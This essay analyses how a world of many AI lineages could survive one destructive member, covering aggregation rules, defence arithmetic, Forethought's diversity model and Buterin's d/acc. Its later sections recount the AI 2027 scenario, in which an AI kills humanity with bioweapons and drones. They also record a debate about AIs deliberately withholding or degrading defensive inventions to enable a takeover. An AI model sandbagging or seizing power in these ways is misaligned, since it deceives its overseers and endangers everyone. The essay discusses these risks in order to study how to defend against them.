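# Making a world of many AIs robust to its worst member: defensive technology, mutual monitoring and containment

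## How one bad member can decide the outcome for all

Several companies in several countries build advanced artificial intelligence, and none controls the others. If that is still true when AI systems can run economies or fight wars, the world will be multipolar, meaning that several AIs or AI-backed actors will hold power and none will rule the rest. The AIs would belong to different lineages. A lineage is a set of AI systems, such as OpenAI's successive GPT models, that share values and methods because they descend from one another or come from one developer.

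Different lineages may want different things, and that variety could be very valuable, but it is also dangerous. If any lineage could build a pathogen that kills nearly everyone, the outcome would depend on the lineage most willing to use it, even if most others behaved well. *The value of moral diversity*, by the research group Forethought, uses the word "destroyer" for an actor intent on destroying most value for everyone. Its simple model sets the value of the future to zero if there is even one destroyer, though Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that a single actor could do so much damage.

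The proposed remedies fall into four groups: speeding up defensive technology, having AIs jointly restrain a dangerous one, getting rivals to agree on limits they can verify, and creating a central authority strong enough to stop anyone anywhere. To compare them, we need an exact account of how the actions of many members produce one outcome for all. Economists worked out the core of such an account in the 1980s.

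### Three rules for combining what members do

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good (something that everyone enjoys, whoever paid for it) need not simply add up. He described three ways in which they might combine. Write $x_i$ for what member $i$ contributes and $X$ for what everyone gets:

- additive (economists say summation or total effort): $X = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$
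- weakest-link: $X = \min_i x_i$, so the smallest contribution sets the result
- best-shot: $X = \max_i x_i$, so the largest one does

Hirshleifer called such a formula a "social composition function", but "aggregation rule" is plainer. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city under siege. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the enemy will climb over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls, one behind another, safety depends only on the highest wall.

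Varian then lets each member choose its own effort, assuming that all members value a working system equally, that effort is more burdensome for some than for others, and that extra effort brings diminishing returns. Under the additive rule, the member that finds effort least burdensome does all the work and the rest contribute nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member, so the member that finds effort most burdensome sets the level for everyone. As more members join from the same varied population, the lowest burden tends to fall and the highest tends to rise, so additive systems become more reliable with size and weakest-link systems become less reliable.

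Here, the differences in cost make the system less reliable. In Varian's model, a weakest-link system with identical members is exactly as reliable with a thousand of them as with two. This matters for a world of many AIs because the hope is to keep them varied.

The two rules also call for different liability law. Strict liability makes a party pay for a failure however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if its care fell below a set standard. In the additive case, strict liability works if it falls on whoever can prevent failure at the lowest cost. The other party, sure of compensation, stops making any effort, but the best plan needed none from it anyway. Under the weakest-link rule, one party making no effort reduces the minimum to zero, so Varian concludes that courts must use negligence instead. For AI, this would favour one minimum standard for every developer over heavy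 liability on the few best placed to prevent harm.

All of this assumes that members want the system to work and differ only in how much effort they will make, but a destroyer wants it to fail. In Varian's terms, its benefit from success is zero or negative, so it contributes nothing however little effort is required, and the group's minimum effort is zero however large the group is. Fines do not help much, because they work only if the offender minds paying and a court survives to impose them.

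Real systems mix the rules. In software, for example, *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) treats bugs as a weakest-link problem (one careless developer is enough), testing as additive, and the architect's design as best-shot. A world of AIs would also be mixed. One lineage's cure for a disease could serve everyone, which is best-shot, and most economic output would be additive. The problem is limited to dangers where a single failure reaches everybody, but there it is severe. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that regulators normally concentrate on the largest firms, whose good behaviour is not enough under weakest-link conditions. Outside AI, Sandler (2006) showed that alliances, counter-terrorism and efforts to curb weapon proliferation call for quite different policies depending on which rule holds.

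When an attacker needs only one opening, the defender must hold every target. The contest is therefore weakest-link for the defender and best-shot for the attacker. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a formula for this contest. If both sides have equal budgets, a defender with one target succeeds half the time. A defender with ten targets succeeds 5% of the time and would need ten times the attacker's budget to reach even odds.

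### Changing the rule

An aggregation rule depends partly on technology and institutions, which people can change. Conversion here means changing the world so that a weakest-link result becomes additive, or nearly so. A bad member then reduces the result by roughly its own share, and the good that the others do still counts.

The worst member's influence on the outcome is a matter of degree. In a short correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, gives each a weight and adds them up. If every weight is one, the rule is additive. If the smallest contribution has weight one and the rest have zero, the rule is weakest-link. If three members contribute 0, 5 and 10, the additive result is 15 and the weakest-link result is 0, while weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give 5. Cornes and Hartley (2006) analyse a family of these intermediate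 "weaker-link" cases in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*. A reform can therefore be worth having even if it shifts only some of the weight away from the worst member.

The clearest worked example of conversion began as an objection to Hirshleifer. His main example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an anxious islander can build a dyke around their whole plot, including the inland side, so that a neighbour's failure floods only the neighbour.

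Brooks also compares the cost of separate and joint protection. If two people split a square island down the middle, a shared sea wall needs four sides' worth of dyke. An anxious owner who rings only their own half needs three, and the neighbour, who can use the new inner wall, needs two more. At a given height, separate protection therefore costs a quarter more, but each owner can pick their own height, and the anxious one stays dry even if the other builds nothing. Brooks finds that the better arrangement depends on how much the owners' wishes differ. Separate dykes are better when the neighbour cares very little about flooding, but if the neighbour cares somewhat more, the saving from building together outweighs their advantages. The inner dyke is a form of containment because it limits how far the damage from one member can spread. Whether an equivalent exists is an open question for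 each AI danger, since a computer network has internal boundaries to strengthen but the atmosphere does not.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides protective measures by the point at which they interrupt a harmful use of AI. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder to attempt or less attractive, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage after it has succeeded. In one of the paper's examples, criminals use AI to write tailored emails that trick a company's staff into granting access to its systems. To avoid such an attack, the company can hide its staff's names and contact details. To defend against it, the company can train staff to spot the emails and limit how many people can open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they stole. For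 attacks on power grids and similar systems, the paper's remedies include spare capacity and rapid repair.

In a world of many lineages, the three ways are to make members less likely to attack, make attacks less likely to succeed, and reduce the harm from successful attacks. The first is broader than what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, because it includes training AIs not to want to attack. They treat control over which AI systems people build and release as a separate approach, which weakens as the number of developers grows. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. Such control also blocks good uses of AI. The second and third ways are appealing largely because they leave members freer to differ.

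In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg similarly divide defences against disasters of every kind into three layers: prevention, response before a catastrophe becomes global, and resilience, meaning that some people survive and rebuild. They find that spending substantially on all three is usually best.

### The arithmetic of leaky defence

Take $n$ members. Over some period each attacks with probability $q$, and defences block a share $d$ of attacks. Any one member then carries out a successful attack with probability $q(1-d)$. If the members act independently, the chance that no attack succeeds is

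$$(1 - q(1-d))^n$$

Suppose each member has a 2% chance of attacking during the period ($q = 0.02$). With ten members and no defence, the chance that the period passes without harm is 82%. Blocking nine attacks in ten raises this to 98%, but with a thousand members the same defence gives only 13.5%. To reach 99% with a thousand members, the defence must block all but about one attack in two thousand ($d \approx 0.9995$).

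Suppose now that a successful attack destroys only a fraction $f$ of what is left. Each member multiplies the surviving share by $1-f$ with probability $q(1-d)$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the expected surviving share is $(1 - q(1-d)f)^n$. Setting $f = 1$, which means total ruin, gives the first formula again.

| Members | Share of attacks blocked | Expected surviving share if one success destroys everything | If each success destroys 1% of what remains |
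|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 82% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | none | about 2 in a billion | 82% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 13.5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 99% | 99.99% |

With a thousand members, containment without defence (82%) does far better than a 90% defence without containment (13.5%). Each of the three ways to convert changes one factor in the product $q \times (1-d) \times f$, so a tenfold cut in any factor has the same effect on the expected share. This is one reason to work on whichever has had the least attention, since a tenfold cut is probably easiest there.

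If some attacks still get through, a fixed cap on damage also fails once there are enough members. With 100,000 members and 90% defence, the expected surviving share falls back to 13.5% if each successful attack still destroys 1%. The expected loss stops depending on the number of members under full conversion, where the cap shrinks as membership grows so that an attacker can destroy only a share equal to its own, $1/n$. The expected loss is then about $q(1-d)$, or 0.2% in this example, whether there are ten members or ten million.

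The period also matters, because the risk recurs. If the 2% is an annual figure, the comfortable case of ten members and 90% defence reaches even odds of ruin after about 35 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a model of this form, in which each of $E$ independent actors has a yearly probability $P$ of ending civilisation. Civilisation survives $y$ years with probability $(1-P)^{Ey}$, and the median survival time is roughly $0.7/(EP)$ years. A million actors, each with one chance in a billion per year, would give about 700 years. Sotos had human biotechnologists mainly in mind but allows machine intelligences to count towards $E$. He treats defence as something that lowers $E$, and counts separate planets as separate civilisations, which is containment by physical distance.

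Sotos gives every actor the same $P$, which he points out is the most favourable assumption for survival. If the same average risk is spread unevenly, survival becomes less likely. In the limiting case, one capable actor is certain to strike, and the other actors' risks make no difference. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same equation to calculate that if 2,755 entities each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time is 251 years. Raising one entity's chance to 15% cuts the median to 4.2 years, so an average over all lineages would hide the member that decides the outcome.

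The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and it can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose a thousand lineages all inherited one hidden flaw from a common training method, so that with probability 2% they all attack at once and otherwise none does. The chance of a period without attacks is then 98% for any $n$, far higher than with a thousand independent risks. But if they do attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks lets about a hundred through. If each of those destroys 1% of what remains, together they destroy about 63% of everything.

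Shared failures plainly harm the defender. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) applies the same arithmetic to missile defence: if each of $W$ warheads is shot down with probability $K$, the chance that none gets through is $K^W$. Suppose the defender fires four interceptors at every warhead and each has an 80% chance of hitting. If misses are independent, all four miss only 0.16% of the time, and the chance of stopping twenty warheads is 97%. Wilkening then allows for common-mode failures, which defeat every shot at a warhead together, such as a radar that never detects it. A 5% risk of such a failure per warhead cuts the 97% to 35%, and firing more interceptors cannot raise it above 36%. Estimates made in advance can also be badly wrong. Wilkening reports that in the 1991 Gulf War the American Patriot interceptor probably hit between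 9% and 25% of the time or less, much lower than engineers had expected, partly because badly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved in flight.

Reaching a figure like $d = 0.9995$ therefore takes many layers of protection that fail for different reasons. The barriers that contain damage must also fail for different reasons, because one exploit may open a thousand compartments if they all run the same code. Sotos suggests that designed software would probably vary less than evolved organisms do, so a weapon against a civilisation of networked machines could be comparatively easy to build.

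## What a variety of AI values is worth when one actor could destroy everything

If survival were all that mattered, a single AI lineage would be safest, because each additional one adds risk. But someone would have to choose that lineage's values, and nobody knows which values are right. A world permanently shaped by the wrong values might lose most of the good its future could hold, even without any attacks.

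### Why not settle on one set of values

Perhaps a single ruler with superintelligent advisers could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, work out what is right, and act on it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, for reasons that depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they expect these truths to strike most people as weird or even alien, so a ruler who learned them might not want to act on them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted only to maximise pleasure, would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and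 what sort of brain produces them most efficiently.

People today agree about a lot, but much of that agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. People have also reflected very little so far. If they started with similar values, they would still mostly agree now even if much more reflection would lead them to very different values, so their current agreement is almost no evidence of where they would end up.

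Some philosophers think moral variety is useful even in ordinary life. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in their outline *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, suggest that a society with both fierce campaigners for justice and gentle, empathetic people is more likely to reach the correct moral outcome. Eric Schwitzgebel, describing their work in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), adds that most unusual moral visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* similarly treats a single all-purpose morality for every AI as the biggest danger and calls for the greatest possible diversity of models.

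None of this tells us how much variety is enough. Forethought tried to put a number on it in April 2026.

### The value of a few devoted actors

Forethought's model is about human "powerholders", the people who will collectively shape the future after AI has transformed the economy. It begins with three kinds:

- Devoted actors (Forethought calls them bodhisattvas) want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. The model takes these to be the correct values.
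- Rivals want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or space that nobody has touched.
- Easygoers want a pleasant Milky Way and don't care much about the rest.

If everything in space were auctioned, the easygoers would bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours. The distant galaxies would stay cheap, and the devoted actors and rivals would divide them. With $B$ devoted actors and $R$ rivals, all equally rich on average, the future would achieve a share $B/(R+B)$ of its possible value, so three devoted actors and one rival would give 75%. With no devoted actors, the value would be about zero, however many easygoers there were.

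A small group of powerholders probably includes no devoted actor, and each new member is another chance of getting one. Once the group is large enough that it almost certainly includes at least one devoted actor or rival, the expected share levels off at the proportion of devoted actors among devoted actors and rivals combined. Adding more powerholders then makes the share less variable but doesn't raise its average.

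Forethought estimates the share of people who are devoted in this sense by multiplying three guesses: between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. Rivals are probably about as common, because they too must care what happens in distant galaxies. Because this range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds a similar amount of expected value, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

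### Trade, shared goods and argument

The auction works because the parties want different things. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about much more, and each thinks the world is better for it.

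On a cosmic scale, the gains could be enormous. Suppose most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small minority wanted to maximise total wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both groups would get nearly everything they wanted if the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other reachable galaxy. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. The arguments in their essay helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

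Such deals mostly fail when both sides always want more. If two groups each value every extra galaxy as much as the last and want to do different things with it, they have little to trade. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. Two people who both value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

A bargain that benefits both sides still needs enforcing. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans on bargains between political opponents. In the basic version, a Democrat and a Republican who each planned to give $100 to their own side would both give it to a charity they liked instead. Large majorities were open to such deals. Their main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, and Pelc's description of the payoffs shows why. Suppose each person values a dollar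 for their own party at 1, a dollar for the other party at −1 and a dollar for the charity at 0.5. If both keep the deal, each gains 100, and if both break it, each gains nothing. But if only one breaks it, that person gains 150 and the other loses 50. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break, which would remove this temptation.

Pelc also points out that a vegetarian who strikes a good bargain with a meat-eater would still prefer a world of vegetarians. At best, perfect trade among people with different causes leaves them as satisfied as people who all share one. Trade therefore makes moral disagreement less harmful, but it gives no reason to create more of it. The reason to do that is uncertainty, since a world that agreed might well have agreed on the wrong thing.

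There is another gain if everyone cares a little about some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or with happy civilisations, which all million people value a thousandth as much as their own copies. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of happy civilisations and is a thousand times better off. In general, if people value the shared good at a fraction $m$ of their private one, they need at least $1/m$ participants to make up for what each gives up. In its essay on diversity, Forethought guesses that $m$ is between one in a million and one, with every order of magnitude equally likely. A thousand participants would then be enough in half of cases and a million in nearly all.

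Each person would most like everyone else to switch while they carry on making copies. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails if one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person can hope to be in the 10% who don't sign. An actor who expects such a deal might alter its own values so that it no longer cares about the shared good and nobody asks it to contribute. Forethought therefore wants power widely spread, but with one government or a few that can tax, and it warns against worlds of millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to keep many lineages without a central power. Taxing is much less extreme than suppressing rivals, but a government that can tax an unwilling lineage has to be stronger than that lineage, at least in some respects.

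Variety may also help powerholders think, because equals who disagree can challenge one another. A dictator surrounded by flatterers and obedient AIs may never hear a serious objection. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. A larger group, up to about 10,000, is more likely to contain someone who would have AIs make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. One such person would probably be enough, since the others could read the results.

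### Adding destroyers

The last kind of actor in the model is the destroyer, and a single one is enough to set the total to zero. In one of Forethought's examples, an actor might value expanding through space as fast as possible and start a race that wastes most of the resources there. In another, an actor might trigger "false vacuum decay", a hypothetical collapse in the structure of space that would spread and destroy everything, or threaten to trigger it to extort concessions.

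Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that the rate of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, again with every order of magnitude equally likely. Averaged over that range, the chance of at least one destroyer is about 9% with 10,000 powerholders, 56% with a million and 98% with a hundred million. With destroyers in the model, adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm beyond that.

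Forethought's overall range for the best number is higher, 10,000 to a million, because it gives the destroyer argument less weight than the others. It thinks the other powerholders would probably see the danger coming. They could, for example, refuse to let a suspected destroyer leave the solar system until it had made commitments they could verify. Forethought also suspects the true best number is above that range, since the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the ugly ways people tend to acquire it.

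To see what defence changes, let $b$, $r$ and $z$ be the rates of devoted actors, rivals and destroyers. With $n$ independent actors, the expected value is approximately

$$V(n) = \frac{b}{b+r}\left(1-e^{-(b+r)n}\right)e^{-zn}$$

The fraction is the share the devoted actors can expect, the bracket is the chance that there is at least one devoted actor or rival, and the last term is the chance that there is no destroyer. If devoted actors and rivals each occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and destroyers at 1 in a million, defences that stop 99 destroyers in 100 would lower the effective rate of destroyers to 1 in 100 million.

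| Independent actors | Expected value without defence | Expected value with defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.45 |

Defence mainly increases how many actors the world can safely hold. Without it, the expected value stays above 0.45 only between about 12,000 and 105,000 actors. With it, the upper limit is over ten million. The best number of actors rises only from about 26,500 to about 49,500, and the value at the peak hardly changes. Because the safe range is so much wider, a world that can stop destroyers doesn't have to get the number of actors right, which matters because nobody will be in a position to choose it.

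Defence matters more if good values are very rare. If devoted actors and rivals are each one in a million, as rare as destroyers, the best result without defence is 0.19 for any number of actors, because a population large enough to include a devoted actor probably includes a destroyer too. The same hundredfold cut raises the best result to 0.48, at about 2.7 million actors.

No amount of defence gets the result above 0.5, because the rivals still take half.

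### From people to AI lineages

Forethought assumes that powerholders differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen people do. It calls this a major limitation even for humans, since a small group that seizes power would probably be close-knit and like-minded. The assumption is a bigger problem for AI, because a million copies of one model have no more variety in their values than a single copy, and different model families trained on similar data by similar methods may have little more.

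Similarity among actors can lower or raise the expected value, depending on how many there are. If 10,000 actors consist of 100 groups with identical values, the expected value falls from 0.43 to 0.01. If a million actors consist of 10,000 such groups, it rises from 0.18 to 0.43, because there are fewer chances of a destroyer. AI almost certainly has too few independent lineages to be near the high end of this range. At these rates, thirty truly independent lineages would have an expected value of only 0.003, and adding almost any new one would be worth the risk.

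That 0.003 isn't a reliable estimate, because people's values vary without anyone planning it, whereas developers try to choose the values of their AIs. If they do this well, good values could be far more common among AIs than among people, and far fewer lineages would be needed. With devoted actors and rivals at 1 in 100 each and destroyers still at one in a million, the best number of lineages is only about 500. If instead every developer makes the same mistake, there may be no devoted lineage, and dividing the universe among thirty wrong sets of values is no better than giving it to one. The rate of destroyers is just as uncertain, since a lineage could become one through an error in training or because somebody built it as a weapon.

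The most important assumption may be that most actors are easygoing. If AIs tend to have goals that can absorb any amount of resources, most of them will be rivals. With 10% rivals and 1 devoted actor in 10,000, the devoted actors can expect about a thousandth of the total, with or without destroyers. Forethought accepts that a few devoted actors achieve little once more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals. The value of variety would then have to come mainly from shared goods, which require AIs to have some values in common and somebody to collect the contributions.

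The model also leaves out threats short of total ruin. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that one group could extort resources from another by threatening to create things the other hates, such as animal suffering on a vast scale. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones, so carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do. The risk of extortion strengthens the case for defence, because a lineage that cannot carry out an attack cannot extort much by threatening one. But defence does not stop threats that a lineage can carry out with its own resources inside its own territory.

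Variety can provide some of this insurance without more lineages. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, MacAskill suggests that several countries could write one AI's constitution together, which would make the AI less likely to serve a single head of state. This would bring more moral views into one lineage without adding an actor that might attack, but a flaw in that lineage's training would still affect everything it controls.

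Conversion is attractive because the benefits and the danger of variety come from different powers. A lineage needs its own resources and a voice that others cannot silence to trade, fund shared goods or argue for an unpopular view, but it doesn't need the ability to kill everyone. In the model, each actor gets both powers together, so the world's value collapses as the number of actors grows. A society that could take away the power to kill everyone, while leaving lineages their resources and voice, would have little reason to fear a large number of them, even if a few were vile.

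## The case for defensive technology without a central guardian

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, thinks a society can take that power away without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people and discouraging those that mostly help attackers. He calls this programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

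Buterin disliked the alternatives. Some technologists wanted to accelerate everything, while many people who feared AI wanted a single international consortium to build it, which he thought could naturally become a world government. He ran nine social media polls asking whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or have everyone wait ten years. Most respondents chose to wait in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a random sample, but the polls suggest that a single guardian would struggle to win consent.

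### Why Buterin ties defence to decentralisation

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. A field is defence-dominant if defending is easier. Buterin thinks this balance partly determines which kinds of government can survive. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its mountains with part of its success in resisting outside pressure. He says the same of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where societies without states long kept their independence. He contrasts both with the open steppes of Eurasia, which are harder to defend.

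Where attack is easy, people need a protector, and anyone strong enough to protect them is probably strong enough to rule them. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin expects such a world to go through a war of all against all and end up ruled by whoever is strongest. He supports this with a few hand-picked regions, which are weak evidence, and he accepts that local bullies can take over places beyond a central ruler's reach.

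Buterin's other reason comes from Gitcoin Grants, a fund that divides money among Ethereum-related projects according to which ones people support. He proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's share, and many participants hated it. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones. Defensive technology reduces the need to punish. An air filter works against any airborne pathogen, so nobody has to decide which lineage has dangerous values, and nobody gains a power they could also use against merely unpopular ones.

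Buterin explains each part of the programme by describing what goes wrong without it. Without the emphasis on defence, power may be spread widely, but there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and holding power permanently. Without decentralisation, central authorities can themselves be a source of danger. He gives the example of Covid, where research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and anyone who cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He concedes that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he doesn't think that kind of restraint can last forever.

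### Four kinds of defence

Buterin thinks the most underrated physical defence is infrastructure that keeps working when supply lines fail. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blasts and initial radiation. Communities that could live without distant suppliers would suffer less from an attack elsewhere. Self-sufficiency is therefore a form of containment, and a self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be the extreme version.

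Biological defence can change the aggregation rule. The reproduction number $R$ is the average number of people each infected person infects. If $R$ is above one, an outbreak can grow from a handful of cases to most of the population, so one attacker can decide the result for everyone. If $R$ is below one, every chain of infection dies out, and each initial case leads to about $1/(1-R)$ cases in total, including itself. With $R$ at 0.5, an attacker who infects 1,000 people causes about 2,000 cases, and one who infects 10,000 causes about 20,000. The damage is then proportional to the number of people the attacker infects directly, much as under an additive rule.

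Buterin estimates how far $R$ could fall in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of AI takeover. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might divide transmission by four. Tests that detect an infection within hours might divide it by three, because people would isolate at once, and modest improvements to the immune system might divide it by 1.5. Together, these would divide transmission by 18. That would be just about enough to stop measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, which usually has an $R$ of 12 to 18 in a population without immunity.

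These are guesses, and the reduction is eighteenfold only if all three measures work. In that case, a pathogen's $R$ of 9 would fall to 0.5 and it would die out. But if its designer found a way to evade the tests, the reduction would be only sixfold, $R$ would be 1.5 and the disease would spread. Buterin therefore also wants sensors that can detect genetic sequences nobody has seen before, which ordinary PCR tests can't do because they look for known ones. If an outbreak starts anyway, he hopes local facilities could produce a vaccine from open instructions within a month. He admits these measures don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise) or mosquito-sized killer drones.

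Computer security is a weakest-link problem wherever many machines run the same code. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will find plenty of bugs. But Buterin argues that once developers have similar tools, they can check every program before releasing it and find the bugs first. Developers can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Sandboxing confines each program to its own part of the machine, so a failure in one program doesn't spread to the others, much as the inner dyke limits a flood in Brooks's island example.

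Buterin expects bugs to survive in software that nobody needs to be secure, or where people haven't worked out what the code should do, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence is fairly weak. He cites a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got from an AI research tool. In his 2023 essay, he also notes that most cryptocurrency has not been stolen in over a decade, although a successful hacker could take it anonymously. He knows he is more optimistic than most security experts.

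Even perfectly verified software is only as secure as the cryptography it relies on, which somebody may later break. In October 2026, Buterin himself warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital money and encrypted messages (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By December, US security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

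Almost everyone agrees that a thief who empties a digital wallet is in the wrong, but people often disagree about which political claims are lies. Buterin therefore prefers defenses against misinformation that need no official judge of truth. Community Notes, on the social network X, adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. Prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, give readers a rough sense of how much a piece of news matters.

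Buterin wants each person to have a loyal AI running on their own device to protect them from an AI that is extremely good at persuasion. Even a slightly weaker AI on the person's side could point out a stronger one's tricks. If everybody used one company's assistant, whoever controlled it could mislead them all at once, whereas a corrupted personal assistant would mislead only its owner. This protection fails if all the personal assistants are copies of one flawed model. Buterin accepts that getting such tools to everyone quickly would be very difficult, but he thinks they would help a lot even if only politicians, civil servants and key programmers had them.

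### Hard targets instead of hunted attackers

Buterin sums up his preference as "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. Hunting every possible attacker requires surveillance everywhere and a power able to enforce it. When there are several powers, each one's hunt for attackers looks threatening to the others. A powerful AI might also take over a central system of surveillance and force and use it to attack, which it couldn't easily do with air filters.

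Fire safety works in much this way. The scientist Michael Nielsen, quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026), observes that we deal with fire by building with different materials, watching for fires and maintaining institutions to put them out, rather than by trying to make matches safe. But these measures include fire codes, which many people dislike and somebody has to enforce, so even defensive measures may need some coercion. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario Buterin was answering, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that societies stop murder by catching murderers because nobody can make everyone wear body armour.

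### The second-strongest AI

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 runs most of the world by 2030. It releases a dozen slow, quiet biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and then uses drones to kill the survivors.

Buterin objects that the leading AI in this story becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now, even though medicine in the same story cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. Even defences that couldn't stop an attack completely might deter it, because an AI that already holds a lot of power has much to lose if there is a good chance its attack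 would partly fail.

Buterin lists three conditions for this to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. The four kinds of defence therefore depend on one another. Filters, for example, won't help if the attacker can switch them off or persuade people that they are pointless.

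In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the safety researcher Abram Demski objected that AIs would be designing the defences in this scenario, and the best AIs would all be on the same side. If a defence would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, suggested that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own fifty. If only the humans came up with a great idea, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle the question, because the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered, and people wouldn't agree on whether that was sinister.

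Davidson also pointed out an advantage of Buterin's view. If the leading AI can easily defeat everyone else, it has to be trustworthy, but if defence works, one trustworthy AI close behind it may be enough, because that AI can design protections that everybody uses. That would move the problem of building trustworthy AI partway from weakest-link towards best-shot. Somebody would still have to build a trustworthy AI, and in the dark ending of *AI 2027* nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

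### Keeping rivals close behind

It is hard to say how close the second AI has to be, but Buterin concludes that defence is hopeless mainly where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He is therefore wary of the idea that a well-meaning laboratory should race to win. He also thinks opposition to open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) is riskier than it looks, though he doesn't want people to speed up the most advanced AI just because they will release it openly.

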